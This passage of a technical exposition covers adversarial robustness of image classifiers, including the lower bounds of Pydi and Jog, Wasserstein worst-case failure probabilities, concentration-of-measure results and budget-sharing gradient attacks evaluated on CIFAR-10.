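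This sets a minimum adversarial risk for every classifier. If a 3 and an 8 are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them. The classifier gives that image a single answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two. Some of the 3s' probability can be matched with equal amounts of the 8s' probability no more than 2ε away. If m is the largest fraction that can be matched this way and the two digits are equally common, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least m/2.

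Pydi and Jog prove that m/2 is also the lowest adversarial risk that classifiers can reach or get arbitrarily close to. If m = 1, no classifier can beat a coin toss under attack. They calculated this minimum for four standard image datasets, including one of handwritten digits, and found values above zero. Some of the adversarial risk therefore comes from the data and the attack size, and better training cannot remove it.

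### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers differ on which altered inputs they count as failures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions. In these definitions, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f(x) is the classifier's answer and c(x) is the true label.

| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if |
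|---|---|
| Changed prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Wrong for the new input | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Wrong for the original input | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |

These definitions can disagree. Suppose a parcel is heavy if it weighs at least 10 kg, but a badly adjusted sorting machine classifies parcels as heavy only if they weigh at least 10.5 kg. A customer can add or remove up to 0.2 kg. The table shows whether the customer can produce an adversarial example under each definition. Its last row is for a second machine with the correct threshold.

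| Parcel | Machine's threshold | Changed prediction | Wrong for the new input | Wrong for the original input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 kg | 10.5 kg | no | yes | no |
| 10.2 kg | 10.5 kg | no | yes | yes |
| 10.6 kg | 10.5 kg | yes | yes | yes |
| 10.1 kg | 10 kg | yes | no | yes |

The customer can bring the 9.9 kg parcel up to 10.1 kg, which makes it heavy. The machine still sorts it as light, which was correct before the change but is now an error. The machine sorts the 10.2 kg parcel incorrectly from the start, and no allowed change alters its output. In the last row, removing 0.2 kg from the 10.1 kg parcel makes it light, and the machine sorts it correctly. Two of the definitions still count this as a success for the customer.

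The right definition depends on whether the change alters the true label. It does for parcels, so it makes sense to judge predictions there against the new input's true label. Slight noise on an image of a 3 leaves it an image of a 3, so the original label remains correct. A perfect classifier has zero adversarial risk at every ε when judged against the new input's true label, but when judged against the original label, it has zero risk only if the classes are far enough apart. Pydi and Jog put the necessary gap at 2ε, which agrees with the argument about the image halfway between a 3 and an 8.

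The W∞ equality holds for all three definitions if we choose the failure set to match the definition. For errors on the original label, the inputs are pairs of image and label, and the label stays fixed. For errors on the new input, we drop the labels and let E be the set of all x with f(x) ≠ c(x). For changed predictions, we replace each image's true label with the classifier's original answer, so the nominal failure probability is zero.

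Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because good classifiers are usually right and small changes almost never alter the true label. If the classifier is right about x, then f(x) = c(x), and a changed prediction is the same as a wrong answer for the original label. The two versions of the adversarial risk can therefore differ by at most p0. The assumption that changes preserve the true label weakens as ε grows. From here on, a failure means a wrong answer for the original label.

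### An attacker with an average budget

A W∞ attacker can move each input by at most ε, even if it moves others less. A W1 attacker only has to keep the average distance moved within ε, so it uses the whole budget on the most vulnerable inputs.

In the example with 100 inputs, a limit of 0.01 has quite different effects.

| The limit of 0.01 applies to | Inputs moved into failure | Failure probability |
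|---|---|---|
| each single change (W∞) | 0 | 1% |
| the root mean square change (W2) | 1 | 2% |
| the average change (W1) | 7 | 8% |

The W2 attacker can move inputs by a mean squared distance of up to 0.01² = 0.0001, which is exactly enough to move one input of probability 0.01 by a distance of 0.1.

Both kinds of limit occur in practice. An attacker faces a limit on each change if every change has to get past a human inspector. A fraudster who can access only a few documents, but can rewrite those as much as he likes, is closer to having an average budget.

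A W1 attacker whose budget gives a cut-off distance of u* moves the same inputs as a W∞ attacker of size u*, so p* over the W1 neighbourhood equals AR(u*), apart from ties. If the input is standard normal and values of 4 or more cause failure, an average budget of 0.1 gives the same worst-case failure probability as letting the attacker change every input by up to 2.37.

The further an image moves, the harder it is to believe that its original label is still correct. An attacker limited only in the average distance it moves images may change a few images of a 3 so much that any reader would see an 8. If the classifier answers 8, this counts as a failure because the label is still 3. Forbidding label changes does not prevent this, because the attacker changes only the image. A W1 worst case can therefore include failures in which the classifier gives the answer that any person would give.

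When the budget is an average, p* can also depend on whether the labels share it. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the attacker one budget for all inputs, which the attacker may use entirely on 8s if the classifier is weakest there. Pydi and Jog apply the limit to each label separately. Any attack that stays within the limit for every label also stays within the shared budget, so a shared budget gives a p* at least as high.

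### From fixed-size attacks to shifts in distribution

A certificate for a W1 neighbourhood also covers every attack that changes each input by at most the same radius, because the W1 neighbourhood contains the W∞ one. Conversely, a low adversarial risk limits the failure probability under a W1 shift, but only if the shift is much smaller than the attack radius.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove an inequality of this kind, building on an argument from earlier work. They have in mind cases such as a device whose designers trained it on data from a simulator and then use it in the real world. Nobody has to be attacking the device, and the adversarial risk serves only as a tool. If W1(P, P0) ≤ μ, then for every R > 0

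P(E) ≤ AR(R) + μ/R

To prove it, take a transport plan from P0 to P whose average distance is at most μ, and draw a starting point X and a destination Y from it. If Y is a failure, there are two possibilities. Either Y is within R of X, in which case X has a failure within R and belongs to E_R, or the plan moved X farther than R. The probability that X belongs to E_R is AR(R). The probability of a move longer than R is at most μ/R, because a larger share of such moves would on its own push the average distance above μ. This last step is Markov's inequality. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound. (If no plan has an average distance of exactly μ or less, plans that come arbitrarily close to μ lead to the same result.)

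The right side does not depend on P, so it bounds p* for the whole neighbourhood. The same proof works for any W_q, with (μ/R)^q in place of μ/R.

We can choose whichever R gives the lowest bound, because R is not a property of the system or the shift. Raising R increases the adversarial risk but makes moves longer than R rarer. In the example with 100 inputs and a W1 radius of 0.01, three values are worth trying, each just below a distance at which more inputs come within reach of a failure.

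| R | AR(R) | μ/R | Upper bound on p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| just below 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| just below 0.2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| just below 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |

The exact value is 8%. The bound is too high because it doesn't count moves of up to R against the budget. In the middle row, it includes the four inputs at distance 0.1 and still allows the whole budget for moves of 0.2, which is enough for five inputs. The four short moves actually use 0.004 of the budget, and the remainder is enough for only three moves of 0.2.

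The dual problem avoids this waste. Setting its multiplier λ to 1/R gives the bound μ/R + E0[max(0, 1 − d(X, E)/R)], which counts an input at distance d ≤ R from failure as 1 − d/R instead of 1. This bound is never higher than that of Campi and colleagues, but testers need to know the distance from each input to the nearest failure. For AR(R), they only need to know whether each input has a failure within R.

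The bound is at most twice the exact value if we know AR(R) and choose the best R. If no ties occur at the cut-off u*, then AR(u*) = p*. The worst distribution moves probability of at most p* over distances of at most u*, so the budget μ is at most u* p*, and μ/u* is at most p*. The bound at R = u* is therefore at most 2p*, and a better choice of R can only lower it. For the standard normal input with failure at 4 and a W1 radius of 0.1, the best R is about 1.75, which gives a bound of 6.9%, compared with an exact p* of 5.1%.

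Campi and colleagues tried their inequality on a geometric problem. They drew 500 points at random from a disc of radius 1 and formed the smallest convex region that contains them all. A failure is a new point outside this region. They allowed a W1 shift of 0.001 and compared 30 values of R. The best value, 0.023, gave an upper bound of 20.9% on the probability of failure.

They then looked for bad distributions to see how tight the bound was. They first moved all the probability in a thin ring at the rim of the disc out to the edge, which produced a failure probability of 7.2%. Much of the probability they moved was already outside the convex region, so moving it didn't increase the failure probability. Moving only the probability just inside the region to just outside it raised the failure probability to 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a shift of 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and the better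 of the two attacks reached 3.7%.

In both cases the bound is less than twice what an actual distribution achieved. The term μ/R accounts for only about 4 of the 20.9 percentage points. The rest is a statistical upper bound on the adversarial risk, which must hold with 99.9% confidence for any operating distribution.

The converse is easier to prove. Suppose that AR(R) = a, meaning that a share a of all inputs lie within R of failure. Moving each of these inputs into E changes none by more than R, so the average change over all inputs is at most R·a. The resulting distribution is within W1 distance R·a of P0 and has failure probability a. (If E excludes its boundary, some changes may have to be very slightly longer than R.) Hence p* over the W1 neighbourhood of radius R·a is at least a.

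For instance, if an attack of size 0.06 succeeds on 10% of the digit images, some distribution at a W1 distance of 0.006 from the operating distribution has a failure probability of 10%. The distance needed may be even smaller. At R = 0.2, the example with 100 inputs has an adversarial risk of 10%, so R·a is 0.02, but only nine inputs have to move, and moving them takes a W1 distance of 0.014.

Together, the two inequalities bound the W1 worst case from above and below in terms of the adversarial risk. If a system's adversarial risk at size R is 1%, it fails at most 2% of the time under any W1 shift of R/100. If the risk is 50%, a shift of R/2 can make the system fail half the time.

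### Why the nominal failure probability misleads under attack

Measuring p* takes much more work than measuring p0, so it needs a justification. The argument for it assumes that an attacker can alter the inputs, can find alterations that cause failures, and gains from those failures. If all three hold, an attacker who can alter inputs by up to ε will turn every input in E_ε into a failure, so the system will fail with probability AR(ε), however small p0 is.

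If nobody can alter the inputs, they keep following P0 and the system fails with probability p0, unless the distribution drifts for other reasons. Often an attacker controls only part of the traffic. If the attacker alters a random share s of the inputs, the failure probability is

(1 − s) p0 + s AR(ε)

A digit network like those of Szegedy and colleagues, with a p0 of 2% and an adversarial risk of 100%, would fail on about 3% of all images if 1% of them came from an attacker. It would still fail on every image from the attacker, and that rate may matter more if those images are forged cheques.

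An attacker who can alter inputs but cannot find failures does little more harm than random noise. But that inability is a weak defence, because attacks can transfer from one network to another and they improve over time. An attacker who needs only one success can also submit ordinary images until one fails. At a p0 of 2%, 150 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Here p0 does matter, because it determines how many attempts the attacker is likely to need.

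If nobody gains from failures, nobody has a reason to look for the worst distribution. Some people may even help the system, for instance by writing their sevens more clearly so that their letters arrive. The worst-case failure probability is then still an upper bound for any drift inside the neighbourhood, but it may be far too pessimistic as a forecast.

The attacker's gain from a failure also limits how far they will change an input. Suppose the attacker gains g from each failure and loses k for each unit of change. Altering an input is worthwhile only if its distance to failure is less than g/k, so the failure probability is about AR(g/k). The multiplier λ from the dual problem corresponds here to k/g, the attacker's loss per unit of change relative to the gain from a failure. Defenders can therefore shrink the inflated failure set by raising k or lowering g, without changing the classifier.

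Many attackers benefit from only some failures. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to let spam through but gains nothing when it blocks legitimate mail. Counting only the failures that help the attacker makes E smaller and lowers p*. For images, this may not help the defender much. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular wrong answer takes only slightly more change to the image than forcing any wrong answer, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger.

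Good average performance may not be enough even when nobody attacks the system. A catastrophic failure of a powerful machine-learning system may quickly cause irreversible damage. A low p0 on the training distribution does not rule this out, because inputs may come from a different distribution and because even a rare failure becomes likely with enough use. If a system fails on average once in a million inputs, the chance of at least one failure in ten million independent inputs is above 99.99%.

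p* deals with the change of distribution but not with heavy use, since p* is a probability too. Nor can it ever be zero in a W1 neighbourhood of positive radius if the system has any failure at a finite distance. The adversary can always afford to move a little probability there. A demand for no failures at all therefore only makes sense with a limit on each change, where it means AR(ε) = 0.

Hardly any classifier could meet this demand for all its errors. The demand is more realistic if E contains only catastrophic failures, not errors that people can notice and correct. For the post office, a misread digit usually means a late letter. If nobody is tampering with the post, the average number of late letters is what matters, and p0 measures it well.

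## Why rare failures can lie close to most inputs

In the example with 100 inputs, ninety were at a distance of 1 or more from failure, so an attacker who could make only small changes never caused more than 10% of inputs to fail. The digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked failed on 2% of ordinary images, yet every image had a failure close by. A small p0 is compatible with both situations. But in some distributions with many dimensions, the first situation is impossible, because any failure set of a given probability, whatever its shape, lies near most of the inputs.

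### Concentration of measure

Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere covers half of the surface, and adding a strip of width 0.1 south of the equator raises the share to 55%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same strip raises it to more than 94%. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a general formula for this. In n dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of width ε together cover at least

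1 − √(π/8) e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. Of all sets that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when inflated, so the formula holds for every such set. Results of this kind are called isoperimetric inequalities.

The squares of the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere must add up to 1, so with 500 coordinates, each is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Almost every point is therefore close to the equator, wherever we put the north pole.

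### Errors in noise

Normal distributions concentrate in the same way. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take one image and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. The noisy copies serve as the operating distribution, and p0 is the share of them that the classifier gets wrong. If p0 is below ½, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most

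−σΦ⁻¹(p0)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. This holds for every classifier.

The proof uses another isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets with a given probability under normal noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) gains the least when inflated. So we only need to check half-spaces. Only the noise perpendicular to the plane matters, and this is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. A half-space with probability p0 therefore starts at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p0) from the original image. Inflating it by this distance moves its edge to the original image, so it then covers half of the noisy copies. Inflating it by any other ε gives the more general bound

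AR(ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p0) + ε/σ)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.1 and p0 is 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of about 0.23 of a failure, since Φ⁻¹(1%) is −2.33. The noise has a length of about σ√n, or 39, because the squares of all 150,528 small changes add up. A noisy copy is thus typically at least 160 times closer to the nearest failure than to the original image.

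Half the probability lies within 0.23 of a failure, so p* is at least 50% at a W∞ radius of 0.23. A W1 radius of 0.12 is also enough, because W1 measures the average distance moved and only half the probability has to move. Many of those inputs need to move less than 0.23, and for a half-space, using their average distance lowers the W1 radius to 0.077. Doubling the W∞ radius to 0.47 raises p* to at least 99%.

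Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little.

| Failure probability in noise, σ = 0.1 | Median distance to failure is at most |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.93 |

The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. If the input is a single normal number with standard deviation 1, and failure occurs at 4 or more, the median distance to failure is 4. The median is also 4 for a normal input with 150,528 values if its failure set is a half-space with the same p0. But 4 is large compared with the single number's typical size of about 1, and small compared with the larger input's typical length of 388. If the ground distance is the root mean square change per value, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In these units, the distance of 0.23 becomes 0.0006, less than a sixth of the step between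 neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

### Experiments with noisy images

The theorem concerns noisy copies, while attackers usually start from a clean image. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean image to the nearest failure is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(p0). Ford and colleagues tested whether a similar relation holds for neural networks, which are not linear. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a multi-step attack to search for the nearest failure.

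Most images had a failure at about the distance expected for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network differed most, and its failures were farther away. The prediction is rough for single images. For example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image were classified as a miniature poodle, which suggests a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

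Ford and colleagues also attacked the noisy copies, using 1,000 copies of each test image and five networks. The median distance to the nearest failure they found was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. The true distances may be shorter, because attacks can miss the nearest failure. But these networks could not do much better against these attacks without making fewer errors on noisy images, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced those errors.

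Measuring the error rate in random noise is a quick way to check proposed defences against adversarial examples. Several published defences for ImageNet had seemed to work only because they stopped attacks from finding the failures. None of them reduced the error rate in noise, so this check would have raised doubts about them early. It can also cast doubt on a defence that works, since an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes better but did no better in noise.

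Errors on noisy images are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two spheres

For photographs, nobody knows the operating distribution exactly, and the correct label of an altered image can be disputed. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems with an artificial task. Each input lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. The attack moves points only along their own sphere, so the correct label never changes and every altered input is one that the operating distribution could produce.

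A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on another 20 million. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

For any classifier, the average distance from points on the inner sphere to the nearest failure can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − p0)/√n. Ten million of the test points lay on this sphere, so by the rule of three, p0 there is at most 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate the limit is 0.22, slightly more than the 0.18 that the attack found. The true p0 may be lower, which would raise the limit, so this network was not necessarily close to it. For less accurate networks, Gilmer and colleagues could measure both p0 and the average distance. They trained 60 networks with three designs and five amounts of training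 data, and the average distance was always close to the limit.

The effect depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100, the attack eventually found no errors in the trained network. At 100, the average distance settled at about 0.7.

One of the three designs has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, so failures can be checked for directly. The network is perfect if 500 coefficients all lie in a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, yet a rough estimate of the failure probability was 10⁻²⁰. For a random point, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small nearly cancel, but an attacker can pick a direction in which they do not. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients were in the range and no adversarial examples existed.

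### Theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every concentrated distribution, meaning one where nearly all inputs are close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. Suppose that failures have a probability of 1%. If more than half of the inputs were far from every failure, concentration would place nearly all inputs, including some failures, close to that set, which is a contradiction. So at least half of the inputs are close to a failure. Applying concentration again to this half shows that nearly all inputs are close to a failure.

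For example, suppose an input consists of n independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and distance is the number of values that change. An inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use implies that an attacker can reach the failure set with k changes from at least a share 1 − e^(−k²/n)/p0 of all inputs, where p0 is the failure probability. With 10,000 values and a p0 of 1%, changing 231 values (about 2.3%) is enough for half of the inputs. With a million values, it takes 2,302 changes (about 0.23%).

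Mahloujifar and colleagues judge an altered input by its new true label, so a perfect classifier escapes their theorem. Shafahi and colleagues judge it by the original label, and their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. They consider images with n values between 0 and 1, which are points in an n-dimensional cube. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube; at most one class can have more. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, where U = 1 means that its images fill the cube evenly. A random image from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

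1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives π.)

The region outside the class's share of the cube has a volume of at least ½, so expanding it by ε covers nearly the whole cube. Safe images can only lie in the remaining volume, so the probability of a safe image is at most U times that volume. If U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is unsafe, even though ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 in 150,528 dimensions.

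But a class with U = 1 would consist of pure noise. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which confines each class to a tiny part of the cube and makes U very large. Even if a class filled a cube with half the side length, U would be 2ⁿ. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem would then give no guarantee for ε below about 26, which is almost half the diagonal of the full cube.

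Shafahi and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This raises the number of dimensions, but they prove that it does not change the best achievable robustness if the allowed change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the added vulnerability came from how they were trained. The robustness of adversarially trained networks scaled with image size about as the theorem predicts.

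They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values per image. Networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs, and they attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of images within each class, which lowers U. The theorems would not apply to a classifier that refused to label most of the cube, but an attacker could then push ordinary images into the region where it refuses.

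### How concentrated real images are

Whether the theorems matter in practice depends on how real images are distributed, which Mahloujifar and colleagues left open. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a counterexample in handwritten digits, where the average distance to the failure set depends far more on its position than on its probability. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others. A half-space at the far end of the most variable direction contains 1% of the images, and the average distance to it is 6.59. A network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its failures was only 1.3. A half-space in a direction with little variation contains 0.01% of the images, and the average distance to it is 0.084.

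Later researchers turned this idea into a measurement by searching for a set that contains a fixed share of the images and gains as few others as possible when inflated. If the best set gains few, a classifier could misclassify that share of the images and still be robust. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic robustness" for the highest robustness that any classifier can achieve on a dataset.

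*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced the first general method for estimating concentration and applied it to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robustly trained networks had much higher adversarial risk than the minimum required by concentration.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among half-spaces for failure sets with lower adversarial risk. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the earlier method had found a failure set with an adversarial risk of 18.1%. The new method found one with 6.3%, only slightly above that set's probability without an attack. A better search can only lower this figure, so the new result replaces the earlier one. At this attack size, the nominal error rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier does not force its worst-case failure probability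 to be high.

The search produces a failure set, but it may be impossible to train a network whose errors fall exactly there. The search also ignores the labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing networks, but argues that understanding the limits requires the labels.

### Larger images

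CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so results might differ for larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in 2026 with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the networks had to match to the generator that made them. They scaled each picture to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, using four designs and four training methods or defences.

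They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by enclosing its images in a box aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. The volume of the box was e^(−λn), with λ averaging 0.80 for seed images 32 pixels wide and 2.91 for those 96 pixels wide. These volumes are rough, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. But the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is useful only if λ is below π times the mean squared change per value. Successful attacks typically needed a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, so λ would have to be below about 0.0003, far below both averages.

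The theorem therefore does not explain why networks fail on such images, but larger images were easier to attack. For each image size, the table gives the change needed to make the most robust network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The total length is the root mean square change multiplied by √n.

| Images | Root mean square change, 64 pixels | Same, 400 pixels | Total length, 64 pixels | Same, 400 pixels |
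|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2 to 5, but its total length rose. Whether larger images are more vulnerable therefore depends on the ground distance. p* is higher for the larger images if the root mean square radius is fixed, but lower if the total length is fixed. The root mean square is the fairer comparison for pictures of the same scene. If the networks had been equally robust at both sizes, in the sense used for the enlarged digits, the total length would have grown by a factor of 6.25, but it grew by a factor of less than 3.

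Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of the weakness, which could be the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. Robustness requires that classes be confined to small volumes and also be far enough apart.

### A floor that no classifier can beat

However well a classifier places its errors, its adversarial risk cannot fall below the minimum set by classes that lie close together. For two equally likely classes, let D be the lowest cost of turning one class's distribution into the other's if moves of up to 2ε are free and longer ones cost 1 per unit of probability. The minimum that Pydi and Jog proved is then

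½(1 − D)

Suppose each input is a single number, normally distributed within each class with standard deviation 1, and the two class means are −2 and 2. For ε = 1, shifting the second class by 2ε = 2 towards the first gives it a mean of 0. The shifted curve then overlaps the first class by 31.7%, and this share does not count towards D. D is therefore 68.3%, and the floor is 15.9%.

| ε | Lowest possible adversarial risk |
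|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 or more | 50% |

The best classifier splits the classes at 0 for every ε below 2. Once ε reaches 2, no rule does better than giving every input the same label.

The same numbers hold in any number of dimensions if the centres of the classes are 4 apart and every value has independent noise with standard deviation 1. With 150,528 values, a typical input is about 388 from the centre of its class. A classifier can still be right 97.7% of the time without an attack, but an attack that moves each input by 2, about half a percent of that distance, reduces its accuracy to chance.

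When the classes differ in spread, the best classifier depends on the attack. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Without an attack, the best rule assigns inputs beyond ±1.36 to the wider class and is wrong 33.9% of the time. Against an attacker with ε = 0.5, the same rule fails 51.9% of the time. Moving the thresholds to ±2.35 lowers the failure rate to 45.5%, the lowest rate possible against this attack. Training for the lowest p0 can therefore produce a classifier with a higher p* than necessary.

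Pydi and Jog calculated this floor for the real datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). The floor applies even to the images used to train a classifier, and it is probably higher for new images. A finite sample leaves gaps between the classes that further images would fill, so a floor computed from a sample is, on average, no higher than the floor for the distribution the sample came from.

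## Searching for the worst distribution and training against it

The exact formula for p* requires the distance from each input to its nearest failure, but nobody knows these distances for a neural network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst change within a given distance is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Many networks use these units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

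An attack can miss the nearest failure, so it can only overestimate these distances, and the formula gives at most p* when it uses them. In the example with 100 inputs and a W1 radius of 0.01, if an attack finds failures at twice the true distances, moving the four nearest inputs takes 0.008 of the budget instead of 0.004, and the remainder is enough for only half of the next one. The attack then demonstrates a failure probability of 5.5%, although p* is 8%.

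For a long time, researchers tested networks only with attacks that limit the change to each input separately, even networks trained against changes limited by one budget for the whole distribution. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed what they believe is the first attack in which all inputs share one budget.

### Sharing a budget by gradient

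Attackers decide in which direction to change an input by trying to raise a loss, a number that grows continuously as the classifier's scores move towards a wrong answer. Checking whether the input is in the failure set rarely reveals a direction, because a tiny change to a correctly classified image almost always leaves it correctly classified.

The attack starts with the gradient of the loss at each input. Let g(x) be the fastest rate at which the loss at x can rise per unit of ground distance, so a small move of length u in the best direction raises the loss by about u·g(x). For Euclidean distance, the best direction is the gradient. If the ground distance is the largest change to any pixel value, the best move changes every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel.

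The next step divides the budget. In a W2 neighbourhood of radius δ, the mean square of all the moves may not exceed δ². Within this limit, the average loss rises most if each input moves in proportion to its gradient:

u(x) = δ g(x)/Υ, where Υ = √(E0[g(X)²])

For example, suppose two equally likely inputs have gradients of size 1 and 7, and δ is 0.1. Then Υ is 5. The first input moves by 0.02 and the second by 0.14, which raises the average loss by about δΥ = 0.5. Moving both inputs by 0.1 would use the same budget but raise the average loss by only 0.4.

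For a general W_q neighbourhood with q above 1, each input x moves a distance proportional to g(x)^(1/(q − 1)). This exponent is 1 for W2 and approaches 0 as q grows, so under W∞ every input moves by the full δ and Υ is the plain average of g. The usual fixed-size attacks are therefore special cases. With the largest pixel change as the ground distance, a single W∞ step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and repeating it in smaller steps gives projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step attack.

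Gradients change as the inputs move, so Bai and colleagues take 50 small steps and recalculate the gradients each time. If a step overshoots the budget, the attack shrinks all the changes by a common factor to bring the altered distribution back to the edge of the neighbourhood.

Measuring exactly how far the distribution has moved requires the optimal transport plan, which takes too long to find. The method instead pairs each image with its own altered version. This pairing can only overestimate the distance between the two distributions, so if the distance it gives is within the allowed limit, the altered distribution is certain to lie in the neighbourhood, and its failure probability is a valid lower bound on p*.

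The bound may be far from tight because this attack uses some of its budget to move images that the classifier still gets right. The optimal adversary would move only inputs that it can make the classifier get wrong.

### How a weak attack hides the worst case

Two losses are common in fixed-size attacks. Cross-entropy grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. Both can keep rising after the classifier has misclassified an image. This does no harm in a fixed-size attack, since each image has its own perturbation limit. But when all images share a budget, the attack wastes part of it on images that are already misclassified.

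Bai and colleagues therefore changed DLR to be zero for every misclassified image, and called the result rectified DLR. They tested all three losses on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. They compared these with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several fixed-size attacks. The table gives the average share of test images that the networks misclassified.

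| Attack | Radius 8/255, largest change to any value | Radius 0.5, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| W∞, AutoAttack | 42.3% | 24.2% |
| W2, cross-entropy | 38.7% | 25.4% |
| W2, DLR | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| W2, rectified DLR | 54.5% | 38.3% |

A tester who had used only DLR would have put the W2 worst case at about 21%, when it is at least 54.5%. The tester could have caught this mistake by comparing the result with W∞, where AutoAttack found 42.3%. At the same radius, p* is at least as high under W2 as under W∞, so a W2 attack that finds only 21% has missed at least half of the failures. The 54.5% is only what the best of these attacks achieved, and nobody knows how much higher p* is.

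A low failure rate under fixed-size attacks does not guarantee a low one under a shared budget. Two large networks of the same design in the collection have W∞ failure rates of 33.4% and 33.9% at 8/255. The first makes fewer errors on unaltered images (7.8%, compared with 11.3%), but it fails on 52.0% of images under the W2 attack, compared with 40.7% for the second. Part of this gap could be because the W2 attack works less well on the second network.

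### Estimating the worst case without an attack

The gradients also give a quick estimate of p*. For a small radius, the highest average loss in the neighbourhood is about δΥ above the ordinary average loss. Let L0 be the average loss on correctly classified inputs and L1 the average loss on failures. If these averages hardly change, each percentage point of new failures raises the overall average by (L1 − L0)/100. The total rise is at most about δΥ, so

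p* ≤ p0 + δΥ/(L1 − L0), approximately

For example, if p0 is 10%, δΥ is 0.3, and the two averages are 0.5 and 2.5, the estimate puts p* at no more than 25%.

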